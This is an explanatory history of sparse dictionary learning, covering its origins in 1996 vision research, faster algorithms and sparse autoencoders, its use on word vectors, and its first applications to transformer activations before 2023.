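# Why sparse dictionary learning reached language-model interpretability only in 2023

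## Sparse dictionary learning before language models, 1996 to 2013

Sparse dictionary learning, also called sparse coding, is a family of methods that learn a long list of parts from data, then describe each data point as a sum of a few of those parts. Neuroscientists set out the approach in 1996 using photographs, and language researchers applied it to word vectors in the 2010s. Almost all of the techniques existed by the end of 2013, but the approach became a central way of studying the insides of language models only in 2023, 27 years after the neuroscientists' work. Zeyu Yun and co-authors had learned a dictionary on the activations of BERT, a Google language model, in March 2021, so the common claim that nothing came before 2023 is too strong. Perhaps wide use on language models had to wait for a theory published in 2022, or perhaps researchers could have started sooner.

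A neural network processes its input through successive layers, each of which computes a list of numbers. The list that a layer computes for one piece of input, such as one word in a sentence, is an *activation*. An activation can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each entry in the list. In many layers, each entry is the output of one neuron.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at some spot in an image or the fact that a text is in French. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat features as directions in activation space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. They warn that this is a substantial claim about networks, and they don't settle on one definition of "feature". Dictionary learning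 requires only the additive part of the claim.

Networks would be easier to interpret if each neuron represented one feature. Some neurons in image networks come close to this, but many others are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues report that single-feature neurons seem rare in large language models.

*Superposition* is one explanation. A space of 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like the faint activity of many others. The interference stays low as long as few features are active at once. Dictionary learning depends on the same condition, called sparsity.

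### The model and its objective

Suppose that each data vector really is a sum of a few directions. Then

x = Da + noise

where x is the data vector, D is a matrix whose columns are the directions, and a is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. The matrix D is the dictionary. Every data point shares it, while each data point has its own a. The dictionary is overcomplete when it has more columns than x has entries. An observer sees only x, and has to work out both D and a.

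O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual objective. The task is to choose D and all the coefficient lists so as to minimise, summed over the data points,

‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

with every column of D held at length one. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute coefficients times a constant λ that sets how much sparsity matters against accuracy. The constraint on the columns closes a loophole. Without it, an algorithm could double every column and halve every coefficient, which would leave the reconstruction as it was and cut the penalty in half for nothing.

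The L1 sum stands in for a more natural penalty, the number of non-zero coefficients. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) note in *K-SVD* that finding the code with the fewest non-zero entries is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Standard optimisation methods can handle the L1 sum.

Algorithms for the whole problem start from a rough or random dictionary and alternate between two steps:

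1. **Find the coefficients.** Hold D fixed, and for each x look for the a that gives the lowest cost. With the L1 penalty this problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a false minimum.
2. **Update the dictionary.** Hold the coefficients fixed, and change the columns of D so that the reconstructions come closer to the data.

The algorithm then repeats both steps. Aharon and colleagues point out that this closely resembles k-means, the common clustering algorithm, which assigns each point to its nearest centre and then moves the centres. K-means is the extreme case, in which each data point may use only one column, with a coefficient of one. As with k-means, the two steps together are not a convex problem, so different starting points can lead to different dictionaries.

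A small example shows what the penalty does. Three unit vectors in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, form a dictionary that is overcomplete by one, because a plane has two dimensions. If the data vector is 0.8 times the second unit vector, the obvious code is (0, 0.8, 0).

Many codes besides (0, 0.8, 0) reconstruct the data perfectly. The three directions are evenly spaced, so they sum to zero, and adding the same number t to all three coefficients does not change the vector. Every code of the form (t, 0.8 + t, t) therefore has zero squared error, but the L1 sum varies with t. It is 0.8 + 3t for positive t, 0.8 + |t| for t between −0.8 and 0, and higher still for t below −0.8. The sum is lowest at t = 0, where only one direction is active.

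The code is sparse because the penalty sums absolute values. A penalty on the sum of *squared* coefficients would have its minimum at t = −0.27, which gives the code (−0.27, 0.53, −0.27) and uses all three directions, because squaring favors several small coefficients over one large one. However, the L1 penalty tends to make the remaining coefficients too small. With λ at 0.2, the full objective is lowest when the surviving coefficient is 0.7 instead of 0.8, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the slightly worse reconstruction.

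### Natural images, 1996 and 1997

Sparse dictionary learning grew out of an attempt to explain why each simple cell in the primary visual cortex (V1) responds to a small striped or edge-like pattern at one position, tilt and scale. On 13 June 1996, Olshausen and Field, two researchers in Cornell's psychology department, proposed in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* that these cells might be an efficient code for the scenes animals see. They conjectured that any natural image is a sum of a few elements from a large set. If so, an algorithm that looks for such elements should find patterns like the ones simple cells respond to, without any information about the brain.

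Principal components analysis, the standard tool at the time, had failed this test. It finds directions at right angles to each other that capture the most variance, and on image patches it yields patterns that stretch across the whole patch. Most of these patterns don't resemble the receptive field of any known cortical cell. Olshausen and Field argued that the method measures only correlations between pairs of pixels, which miss some of the structure in lines and edges.

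They minimized the two terms given above, squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the coefficients. They tried three formulas for the penalty, one based on a bell curve, the logarithm of 1 + x², and the absolute value |x| (the L1 penalty), and all three gave similar results. Later writers, including O'Neill and Klindt, credit the 1996 paper with the L1 objective. That is fair for the idea, but the image run that Olshausen and Field reported in detail used the logarithm.

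Before turning to photographs, they tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known parts: single pixels, gratings, and overlapping Gabor functions (short striped patches that fade out at the edges). The algorithm recovered the parts each time, even the Gabor functions, which were not orthogonal. This check is impossible on real data such as photographs, because the true parts are unknown.

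Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions (their word for dictionary columns) on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. They used about 400,000 patch presentations and updated the functions after every hundred. Nearly all of the functions became small, tilted, edge-like patterns at various scales. These matched real simple cells well but not exactly. On average, they were selective to a range of spatial frequencies of 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 in the cells, and were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about twice in the cells. Training also made the code sparser. The entropy of the coefficients fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, and their kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large, rose from 7 to 20. The reconstruction error at that point was 10% of the image variance.

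Olshausen and Field concluded only that two goals, preserving information and keeping the code sparse, are enough to produce the main spatial properties of simple cells. They left open how to explain other properties, such as sensitivity to the direction of movement, and the strongly nonlinear cells further along the visual pathway.

The 1996 dictionary had 192 functions for patches of 256 pixels, so by that count it was not overcomplete. The comparison is less clear because Olshausen and Field measured overcompleteness against the meaningful dimensions of the input, and they had filtered out the finest detail. The algorithm allowed for larger dictionaries, and *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, their longer paper of December 1997, focused on overcomplete ones. When a dictionary has more directions than the input has dimensions, different directions can account for the same input,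 and the sparsity penalty brings in only those that are needed. A unit's response is therefore not purely linear in the input, because it also depends on which other units account for the image better. Olshausen and Field offered this as a possible explanation for the weak nonlinearities that physiologists had measured in simple cells.

### Faster algorithms and guarantees, 1999 to 2009

The 1996 procedure was slow because it used gradient descent in both halves of the alternation. Over the next decade, researchers in signal processing, who wanted sparse codes for tasks such as compression and noise removal, replaced each half with a better method.

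The *method of optimal directions*, or MOD, dates from a 1999 conference paper by Kjersti Engan and two colleagues. It improves the dictionary step. Once the coefficients are fixed, finding the best dictionary is ordinary least squares, and that has an exact answer. With the data vectors as the columns of a matrix X and their codes as the columns of A, the answer is

D = XAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

followed by a rescaling of the columns to length one. Aharon and colleagues show how this relates to the earlier rule: endlessly many small gradient steps by Olshausen and Field's formula, with the codes held still, would end at the same matrix. MOD jumps there at once. For the coefficient step it used greedy or approximate solvers, and Engan, in the thesis that develops the method, gives the reason, which is that an exact search for the best sparse code is not practical.

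MOD has to invert a matrix in every round. *K-SVD*, published by Aharon and colleagues in November 2006, avoids this by updating one column at a time. It gathers the data points that use the column and subtracts what all the other columns contribute to them. It then uses a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, to fit the remainder with a new column and new coefficients. Updating the column and its coefficients together, rather than holding the coefficients fixed as MOD does, speeds up convergence. K-SVD also works with any solver for the coefficient step. Aharon and colleagues expected computing time to matter less as computers improved, and thought that dictionaries learned from data could then outperform the fixed sets of functions, such as wavelets, that engineers normally used.

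*FISTA*, a fast solver for L1 problems, improves the coefficient step. Beck and Teboulle presented it in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, published online on 4 March 2009, and applied it to sharpening blurred images. They started from ISTA, a simpler and popular algorithm that alternates between two operations. It takes a gradient step to lower the squared error, then moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, setting to zero any that would cross it.

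In the three-direction example, with λ at 0.2, a step size of one third and a start from zero, ISTA's first pass gives (−0.2, 0.47, −0.2), so all three directions are active. The two unwanted coefficients then shrink by about 0.02 a pass and reach zero at the tenth, which is slow for a problem with three unknowns. Beck and Teboulle proved that the gap between ISTA's objective value and the minimum is at most proportional to 1/k after k passes. FISTA starts each step from a combination of the two previous results, which adds almost no computation and improves the bound to 1/k². To make the guaranteed gap a hundred times smaller, ISTA needs a hundred times as many passes and FISTA ten times as many. In their first deblurring tests, FISTA's advantage reached several orders of magnitude.

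A fast solver is of little use if many sparse codes fit the same data equally well. Sparse recovery theory, much of it called *compressed sensing*, gives conditions under which only one sparse code fits. One condition depends on the dictionary's coherence, μ, the largest absolute inner product between any two of its columns. Coherence is zero when all columns are at right angles and one when two of them coincide. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that a code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active directions is the unique sparsest code of its vector.

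In the three-direction dictionary μ is 0.5, so the bound is 1.5. It covers codes with one active direction and no more. That limit is real: the vector made of 0.5 along the first direction and 0.8 along the second is also 0.3 along the second minus 0.5 along the third, and both codes have two active entries. (Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, quote the bound without the division by two. On that version codes with up to three active directions would be unique, and this vector shows that they are not.)

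Coherence bounds are pessimistic because they cover the worst case. The better-known results of compressed sensing hold with high probability. O'Neill and Klindt, citing Donoho's 2006 work, state that M measurements are enough to recover a vector with N entries, at most K of them non-zero, when M is larger than some constant times K log(N/K). The measurements must also satisfy a technical condition, which is roughly that different sparse vectors produce clearly different measurements. With 10,000 possible features and 20 active at a time, K log(N/K) is about 124. Leaving aside the constant, a few hundred numbers could therefore be enough to recover the values of 10,000 features, if few enough of them are active.

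That is nearly a description of superposition, and Elhage and colleagues call the two ideas closely related. But the guarantees only show that a solver can find the right coefficients when the dictionary is already known. For a language model, the dictionary has to be learned from data, and the guarantees do not show that an algorithm will learn the right one.

### Sparse autoencoders up to 2013

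All of these algorithms solve a new optimisation problem for every data point. This is avoided by an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to reproduce its input through a hidden layer. Its first half, the encoder, computes the hidden values in one pass, usually with a matrix multiplication followed by a simple nonlinear function. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies the hidden values by another matrix to rebuild the input. If few hidden units are active for each input, the decoder's matrix is a dictionary and the hidden values are the sparse code. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together by gradient descent, rather than alternating between two steps.

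Several groups built versions of this in the late 2000s. Makhzani and Frey review them and criticise most. Honglak Lee and colleagues in 2007, and Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton in 2009, penalised each hidden unit whose average activity over the whole data set strayed from a low target. This keeps every unit inactive most of the time, but many units can still fire together on the same image, so the code for a particular input may not be sparse. In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun trained an encoder to predict the codes that a slow solver would find, but, by Makhzani and Frey's account, it used a dictionary supplied in advance.

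Makhzani and Frey, at the University of Toronto, proposed a simpler design in December 2013. Their *k-sparse autoencoder* computes all the hidden values, keeps the k largest, and sets the rest to zero. It has no L1 penalty and no other nonlinearity. Exactly k units are active for every input, so the experimenter sets the sparsity directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. The method also avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes in the surviving coefficients.

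In the three-direction example, the inner products of the data vector with the directions are (−0.4, 0.8, −0.4). Keeping only the largest gives the right code, (0, 0.8, 0), in one pass, whereas ISTA needed ten to clear away the other two directions. Makhzani and Frey proved more generally that if k directions are active with positive coefficients, and k times the coherence μ is at most half the ratio of the smallest active coefficient to the largest, then the k largest inner products belong to the active directions. This condition is strict, since with ten equally strong active directions it requires a coherence of 0.05 or less.

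Sparse autoencoders gain speed by encoding in one pass, but they lose some accuracy when two or more directions are active. In the example, a vector with 0.5 along the first direction and 0.8 along the second has inner products of 0.1, 0.55 and −0.65. The two largest belong to the right directions, but the values are badly off because the directions overlap, so each one's score is affected by the others. Different encoder weights could correct the values for this pair, but only by making them worse for other pairs. O'Neill and Klindt proved in 2024 that an encoder made of one linear map and one simple nonlinearity cannot match the best possible sparse codes when there are more directions than dimensions and two or more directions may be active together.

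Makhzani and Frey also encountered dead units, a problem later familiar to users of sparse autoencoders. When k is small, a few units are selected early in training, improve as a result, and keep being selected, while the others are never updated and stay dead. To prevent this, they started with a large k, such as 100, and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

Makhzani and Frey tested the method on image classification. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they trained 1,000 hidden units without labels and then fitted a simple classifier to the resulting codes. The k-sparse codes gave an error rate of 1.35% at k = 25. Three other methods of learning features without labels gave error rates between 1.80% and 1.95%, and a combination of two of them gave 1.60%. At k = 10 the error rose to 2.10%, because the units represented whole digits instead of parts of digits.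 The method lost its advantage when they trained the whole network with labels. Their best deep version had an error rate of 0.97%, while a deep version of one of the other methods reached 0.85%. When trained on small patches of colour photographs, the units learned the same edge-like patterns that Olshausen and Field had found.

Makhzani and Frey explicitly derived their autoencoder as an approximation to sparse coding that needed less computation, so the link between autoencoders and sparse coding was in print by 2013, ten years before sparse dictionary learning reached language-model interpretability. They also built it to scale, and recommended it for problems too large for conventional sparse coding. It needs only matrix multiplication and sorting, and it ran on a single consumer graphics card. But they measured classification error. They printed pictures of what the units had learned,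 but they had no score, and no reason to want one, for whether a unit stood for one intelligible thing.

### Neurons as the code and neurons as the data

In x = Da, the neurons can take either of two places, and the two fields put them in different ones.

In Olshausen and Field's model, x was the image and the coefficients in a were the neurons. Their theory was that neurons are the sparse code of a stimulus, with each neuron standing for a part of the scene and few active at a time. Researchers could therefore learn what the parts were by looking at neurons one by one, as physiologists had been doing for decades.

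In interpretability research, the neurons are on the other side of the equation. There x is the activation, the list of neuron outputs, and a is the sparse code, which has to be inferred because no instrument records it directly. A neuron is then more like a pixel in the 1996 experiment, since it takes part in many features and may be active nearly all the time.

Learning a dictionary from the neuron activations of a trained network was a small technical step, because the algebra is the same as in earlier sparse dictionary learning. But it required a reason to doubt that neurons were the units of meaning, and there was none in the earlier literature. Researchers who brought sparse coding into machine learning mostly treated it as a way to build networks. Lee and colleagues built a sparse network to model V2, the visual area next to V1, and Makhzani and Frey wanted hidden units that would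 make a good classifier. In both cases, the sparse units were neurons in a new network rather than a dictionary learned from the neurons of a finished one.

Olshausen and Field could compare their basis functions with recordings from real cells and report how closely the numbers agreed. No comparable recordings exist for the features of a language model, so a researcher who had learned a dictionary on a model's activations in, say, 2014 would have needed another way to show that its directions meant anything.

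### What was available by the end of 2013

- The objective, squared error plus a sparsity penalty, with the absolute value among the tested penalties (1996).
- A way to check an algorithm: compose artificial data from known parts and see whether it recovers them (1996).
- An account of overcomplete dictionaries, in which directions compete to explain the input (1997).
- An exact dictionary update for fixed coefficients, in MOD (1999), and a column-by-column update that revises the coefficients too, in K-SVD (2006).
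- Conditions under which a sparse code is unique and recoverable, given the dictionary (2003 and 2006).
- A fast solver for the coefficients under an L1 penalty, in FISTA (2009).
- Encoders that produce approximate sparse codes in a single pass (from 2007 on).
- An autoencoder with an exact sparsity level, a derivation from sparse coding, a remedy for dead units and an implementation for graphics cards (December 2013).

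## Word vectors as sparse sums of meanings, 2012 to 2020

Language researchers first applied sparse dictionary learning to word vectors. A *word vector*, or word embedding, is a fixed list of numbers, often 300, that an algorithm learns for a word from the contexts it appears in. Two widely used algorithms are word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014). Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vectors made good inputs for programs that sorted news stories or judged whether a film review was favourable.

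Readers could not interpret the individual numbers in a word vector. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) examined the dimensions with the largest values in the GloVe vector for "mathematics" and listed other words with large values on each. One dimension's list was "intelligence, government, foreign, security". Another's was "kashmir, algorithms, heat, computational", and that dimension was also among the strongest for "remote". Dimensions like these are the word-vector equivalent of polysemantic neurons.

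Directions combining several dimensions of a word vector seemed to carry meaning. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed in 2013 that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Gender therefore looked like a direction that could be added or removed, even though no single dimension represented it. Dictionary learning depends on this additive structure, and word-vector researchers had evidence for it ten years before the method became popular for language models.

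Ambiguous words were a second reason to try the method. "Tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, but it has only one vector. If that vector is a sum of a few parts, one for each sense, a sparse code might separate them.

### From word counts to finished vectors

Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell published *non-negative sparse embedding*, or NNSE, in 2012. It takes a table of how often words occur near each other and factorises it into sparse codes with no negative entries. Subramanian and colleagues explain the psychological motive for excluding negative entries with the example of Pittsburgh. People asked to describe the city might mention its bridges and erratic weather, but they don't mention that it lacks the Statue of Liberty. NNSE built new word vectors from the counts, so it did not explain the vectors any existing model had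 learned.

Murphy and his co-authors used the *word intrusion test* to check whether their dimensions meant anything. Jonathan Chang and colleagues had introduced the test in 2009 for topic models, which are programs that find themes in collections of documents. In the usual version, the experimenter takes the four words with the highest values on one dimension and adds an intruder, a word that scores low on that dimension but high on another. A person sees the five words in random order and has to pick the intruder, which is easy if the other four share a meaning. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

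In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues started from existing word vectors instead, which brought the method much closer to its later use. They learned a dictionary for each of four sets of vectors, using the usual L1 objective plus a small penalty on the size of the dictionary's entries. For the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, the dictionary had 3,000 directions, and about 91% of the coefficients were zero. That left roughly 270 active directions for each word, almost as many as the 300 numbers in the original vector, so the codes were sparse only relative to their length.

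The new codes raised the average score on seven benchmark tasks, including judging sentiment, classifying questions and sorting news stories, from 71.0 to 75.2. Faruqui and colleagues also ran the intrusion test on the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each set of vectors. Three judges found the intruder 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% of the time with the sparse codes.

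### Atoms of discourse

Faruqui and colleagues showed that sparse codes were useful but did not explain why a word vector should be a sum of parts. Arora, Li and colleagues offered an explanation in January 2016 in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, a Princeton preprint that reached a journal in 2018. They claimed that the senses of a word lie "in linear superposition" within its vector. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues built a theory of neural networks around the term "superposition".

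Arora and colleagues used a simplified model of text in which each point has a current topic, represented by a vector c. A word w with vector v appears with probability proportional to exp(c · v), so the most likely words are those whose vectors point the same way as the topic. From this model, they derived that a word's vector is approximately the average of the vectors of the words around it, after a linear transformation that is the same for every word.

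The result about senses follows from the averaging. Suppose a word has two senses, which occur f₁ and f₂ times in the corpus. The average over all its contexts is then the average over the contexts of each sense, weighted by how common that sense is:

v ≈ [f₁/(f₁ + f₂)] v₁ + [f₂/(f₁ + f₂)] v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the vectors the two senses would have if someone had labelled every occurrence by hand and treated the senses as separate words. If three quarters of the uses of "tie" were about clothing and the rest about sport, its vector would be 0.75 times the clothing vector plus 0.25 times the sport vector.

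To test the formula, Arora and colleagues made artificial ambiguous words. They paired words at random, replaced both words in each pair with a single invented word throughout the text, and learned vectors for the invented words from the altered text. With ten pairs, the learned vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to the predicted ones, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still above 0.7. The parts were known in advance, as in Olshausen and Field's artificial images, but the experiment tested only whether they add up as predicted, not whether an algorithm can recover them from the sum.

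Recovering a word's separate senses from its vector is harder, because any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in endlessly many ways. Arora and colleagues dealt with this by making words share a small set of directions, which they called *atoms of discourse*. If there are far fewer directions than words, the direction used for the clothing sense of "tie" also has to serve for "shoe" and "jacket". They ran K-SVD on 300-dimensional vectors learned from a Wikipedia corpus of 3 billion tokens, and settled on about 2,000 directions, with at most five for each word.

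Arora and colleagues settled on 2,000 atoms through a stability check. When they repeated the algorithm from different random starting points, many of the same atoms came back, and merging two dictionaries and removing duplicates gave one of about the same size. That is some evidence that the atoms reflect the data rather than the starting point. The words nearest to the five atoms for "tie" were about trousers and blouses, league seasons, goalless matches, electrical wires, and opera singers. Arora and colleagues warn that the last one or two atoms in a list are often mistakes, as happened here. They also excluded about 100 atoms that seemed to have no meaning.

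They proposed a new test, the *police lineup*, in which a person or program sees an ambiguous word and 20 candidate senses, each described by eight related words, and must pick the true ones. The test covered 200 words with 704 senses between them. When the program returned four senses for each word, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, about as well as graduate students who were not native speakers of English. The same procedure run on NNSE vectors scored 25 points lower on the first measure and 28 points lower on the second. The program used the original word vector as well as the atoms, because two thousand atoms are too few to distinguish all the senses in an English dictionary.

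*Toy Models of Superposition* later described the same arrangement as a dictionary of 2,000 directions in a space of 300 dimensions, with five in use at a time, but explained it differently. In Arora and colleagues' model, a word's senses add up because its vector averages over its contexts, which would happen even if the space had plenty of room. Their theory therefore gave no reason to expect the neurons of a deep network to behave the same way.

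### From word vectors to network activations

Gabriel Goh expected a similar sparse structure inside neural networks. His blog post *Decoding The Thought Vector* (2016) proposed treating a network's activations as "an encoding for a simpler, sparse data structure", which a variant of K-SVD could recover.

Goh applied sparse coding to vectors from two networks, according to *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018). One was a variational autoencoder, and the other was an image captioner, which turns a picture into a vector and then writes a sentence from that vector. Both networks compute a new vector for each input, whereas word vectors come from a fixed list. Dictionary learning on the activations of a trained network therefore dates back to at least 2016. Elhage and colleagues later credited Goh with extending Arora's idea to other kinds of embedding.

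*Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* extended the approach to a sentence autoencoder, a network whose input and output were both text. It compared two methods: applying sparse coding to the sentence vectors after training, and constraining the network during training to produce sparse ones. It also raised a doubt about the first method, because a network trained without pressure towards sparsity may mix its features in a way that is hard to undo.

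### SPINE, a sparse autoencoder in 2017

The closest forerunner of the later work on language models was SPINE, a sparse autoencoder that Subramanian and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described in a 2017 preprint. They trained it on 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors for 15,000 common words, gave it a hidden layer of 1,000 units, and interpreted each unit by the words that activated it most.

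Word vectors are closely related to neural-network activations. Skip-gram, a version of word2vec, is a neural network with a single hidden layer, and a word's vector is the activation of that layer when the word is the input. The important difference is that a word vector is the same in every sentence, whereas the activations of a modern language model depend on the surrounding text.

Subramanian and colleagues combined three terms in their training objective. The first was squared reconstruction error. The second penalised a hidden unit if its average activity over all the words rose above 0.15. Makhzani and Frey had pointed out that limiting the average does not make individual codes sparse, so the third term added z(1 − z) for each unit's value z, which lay between 0 and 1. This penalty is zero at both ends of the range and highest in the middle, so it pushed each value towards 0 or 1.

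They also tried an ordinary L1 penalty, but to make the units as coherent as those from their own combination, they had to set it so high that the reconstructions became poor. The combination they preferred allowed much less sparse codes than Arora's. Its average activity of 0.15 across 1,000 units is equivalent to 150 units fully on for each word, while Arora's codes used at most five atoms per word.

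The intrusion test used 300 dimensions sampled at random from each set of vectors. Three paid online workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. With the GloVe vectors, workers found the intruder 23% of the time on the original dimensions, 28% on those from Faruqui and colleagues' method, and 68% on SPINE's. With word2vec, the figures were 26%, 42% and 75%. Workers did barely better than guessing on the original dimensions, while most of SPINE's were intelligible.

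The older method's poor result calls for some caution, because a study a few years later got a very different one. In *Word Equations* (2020), Adly Templeton, a student at Williams College, used the same sparse coding program as a baseline and found that people picked the intruder 77% of the time.

| Intrusion test | Original vectors | Faruqui and colleagues' method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
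| Faruqui and colleagues, four sets of vectors | 57% | 71% | none |
| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |
| Templeton, fastText | 31% | 77% | 80% |

Several differences between the tests may explain the spread in results. Subramanian and colleagues limited the baseline to 1,000 directions to match SPINE, while Templeton used 3,000, the number the baseline's inventors had chosen for vectors of this length. Faruqui and colleagues tested only the dimensions with the highest variance. Templeton left out rare and capitalised words, and did not require the intruder to score high on another dimension. Sparse codes beat the original vectors in every test, so the advantage of sparsity seems reliable, but a single score from one of these tests is weak evidence of how good a dictionary is.

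### Word factors

Bruno Olshausen, who had proposed sparse coding for images in 1996, joined the work on word vectors in 2019 as the last author of *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. They learned 1,000 directions, which they called *word factors*, from 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. Their method was close to the one from the 1990s. It had an L1 penalty, allowed no negative coefficients, and used FISTA as the solver. Training took two to three hours on one consumer graphics card.

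"Word Embedding Visualization via Dictionary Learning" (2019) named each factor after the words whose vectors gave it the most weight. Most factors were easy to name, with labels such as "medical", "superlative" or "female", and fewer than 10% could not be identified. The vector for "apple" was mainly a sum of factors for technology, fruit, desserts and living things. Some factors were grammatical. The vector for "won", for example, combined factors for matches and awards with one for the past tense.

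Zhang and colleagues went further than their predecessors by editing vectors. Adding four times the "female" factor to the vector for "king" gave a vector closest to "queen", and adding four times the "vehicle" factor to "hospital" gave one closest to "ambulance". They list eight such examples but give no success rate. No network was using the edited vectors, so the only outcome was which word was nearest in the space.

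Second, they used factors to diagnose errors and quirks in sets of word vectors. In one set of GloVe vectors, "king" had a strong "bedding" factor. This factor disappeared in vectors trained on Wikipedia alone, presumably because Wikipedia mentions king-size mattresses less often. In fastText, an algorithm that builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling, "sing" had an abnormally strong factor for the "-ing" form of verbs, apparently because the algorithm treated the end of the word as a suffix. In this case, the dictionary explained an error in the system that had produced the vectors, which is close to what interpretability researchers later wanted from the method.

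Zhang and colleagues also used the factors to raise GloVe's score on analogy questions of the king and queen type from 72.7% to 78.0%. They required the answer to have more of the relevant factors than words from the opposite category. "Queen", for example, had to be more "female" than the male words in the same set of questions. The comparison slightly favors the factors, since plain vector arithmetic does not use those categories.

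### Doubts about sparse codes

Templeton, who used sparse coding in *Word Equations*, made the most direct criticisms of it. The paper describes each word as a sparse sum of other words, so every direction in the dictionary has a name. In one example, "carbon" is 0.79 times "nitrogen" plus 0.3 times "fossil", with smaller amounts of "wood", "atoms", "greenhouse" and several grammatical directions. Templeton concluded that sparse coding had two serious drawbacks. It adds noise, because the sum never quite equals the original vector, and it can give similar vectors very different codes.

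The second problem arises when a dictionary contains near-duplicates. Suppose two of its directions are only 2 degrees apart. If one vector lies along the first direction and another lies along the second, each gets a code with only its own direction active. The vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but their codes share no active entries. Real dictionaries contained such near-duplicates. Zhang and colleagues found that several factors often had nearly the same meaning, and had to group them before using them on analogies.

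Templeton's analogy results show the effect of both drawbacks. The original fastText vectors had 88% accuracy. A weak sparsity penalty left an average of 127 non-zero entries per word. At that level, the vectors rebuilt from the codes still scored 83%, but the codes scored only 50%. Most of the loss therefore came from comparing words by their codes rather than from imperfect reconstruction. With a stronger penalty and about 20 entries per word, few enough for a person to read, even the rebuilt vectors scored only 33%.

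Directions were also hard to name. In a classifier of film reviews, one direction that counted towards a positive verdict was labelled "shall", which at first seemed absurd. The words with the highest weights on it were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", so it probably stood for a formal, old-fashioned tone. Templeton warned that people labelling directions by hand can miss such patterns, and that the field had no account of what makes a word vector interpretable. The intrusion test measures whether the top words on a direction belong together, but it leaves out weaker activations and cannot show whether a model uses the direction.

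### What the authors wanted from the method

Most of these researchers saw sparse codes as better word vectors. Faruqui and colleagues wanted features that other language-processing programs could use, and they chose their dictionary sizes by score on a word-similarity benchmark. Arora and colleagues wanted to find the senses of words without hand-labelled examples. Templeton wanted inputs that would make a simple classifier interpretable.

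Subramanian and colleagues cared more about interpretability, and called their intrusion scores the key result. Yet they kept their hidden layer at 1,000 units, because layers of 2,000 or more severely reduced performance on the benchmark tasks, even though they gave more coherent and interpretable dimensions. A researcher who only wanted to know what the original vectors contained would have had good reason to prefer the larger dictionary.

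None of the work on word vectors tried to explain how a network computes its output. Word vectors offered little opportunity for that, because they are a lookup table and any further computation happens in a separate program. Goh's networks did have later layers, which turned the vector into a picture or a caption, and he described his technique as reverse engineering. But his proposal was about what the vector encodes, and did not extend to tracing how later layers use each part of it.

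Several researchers pointed towards deep networks. Subramanian and colleagues were investigating ways to induce sparsity at multiple hidden layers of more sophisticated networks, which would change the networks instead of decomposing them as they were. Templeton wrote in 2020 of wanting to understand how sparse coding methods apply to deep learning models. Zhang and colleagues came closest to the later programme. They considered it a limitation that their vectors ignored the sentence in which a word appeared, and they proposed applying dictionary learning to context-dependent vectors and to attention-based models, citing the original transformer and BERT papers. They also mentioned preliminary results in which the method carried over to several transformer models. Yun and co-authors published this line of work in March 2021.

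## The first dictionaries for transformer activations, 2020 and 2021

By the end of 2018, language models such as ELMo and BERT were computing a new vector for each occurrence of a word, so "rock" got one vector in a sentence about a band and another in a sentence about a quarry. These *contextual* vectors are network activations, and they were no easier to interpret than fixed word vectors.

Early work on making contextual vectors sparse aimed only at *word-sense disambiguation*, deciding which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence uses. *Sparse associative memory based on contextual code learning for disambiguating word senses* (Sobroza, Kim-Dufor and colleagues, 2019) trained an autoencoder to turn the 1,024 numbers that ELMo computes for the ambiguous word into a code made of groups of units, with exactly one unit active in each group. A second network then matched codes to senses using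 labelled examples.

Their most compact version had 32 groups of 32 units. Its codes for two sentences about rock as a building material differed in 16 of the 32 groups, while the code for a sentence about a rock band differed from them in 26 and 25 groups. The codes took up about a two-hundredth of the space of the ELMo vectors and still worked better for choosing word senses. Their F1 score, which combines the share of answers that are right with the share of right answers found, was 72.5%, against 69.0% for ELMo.

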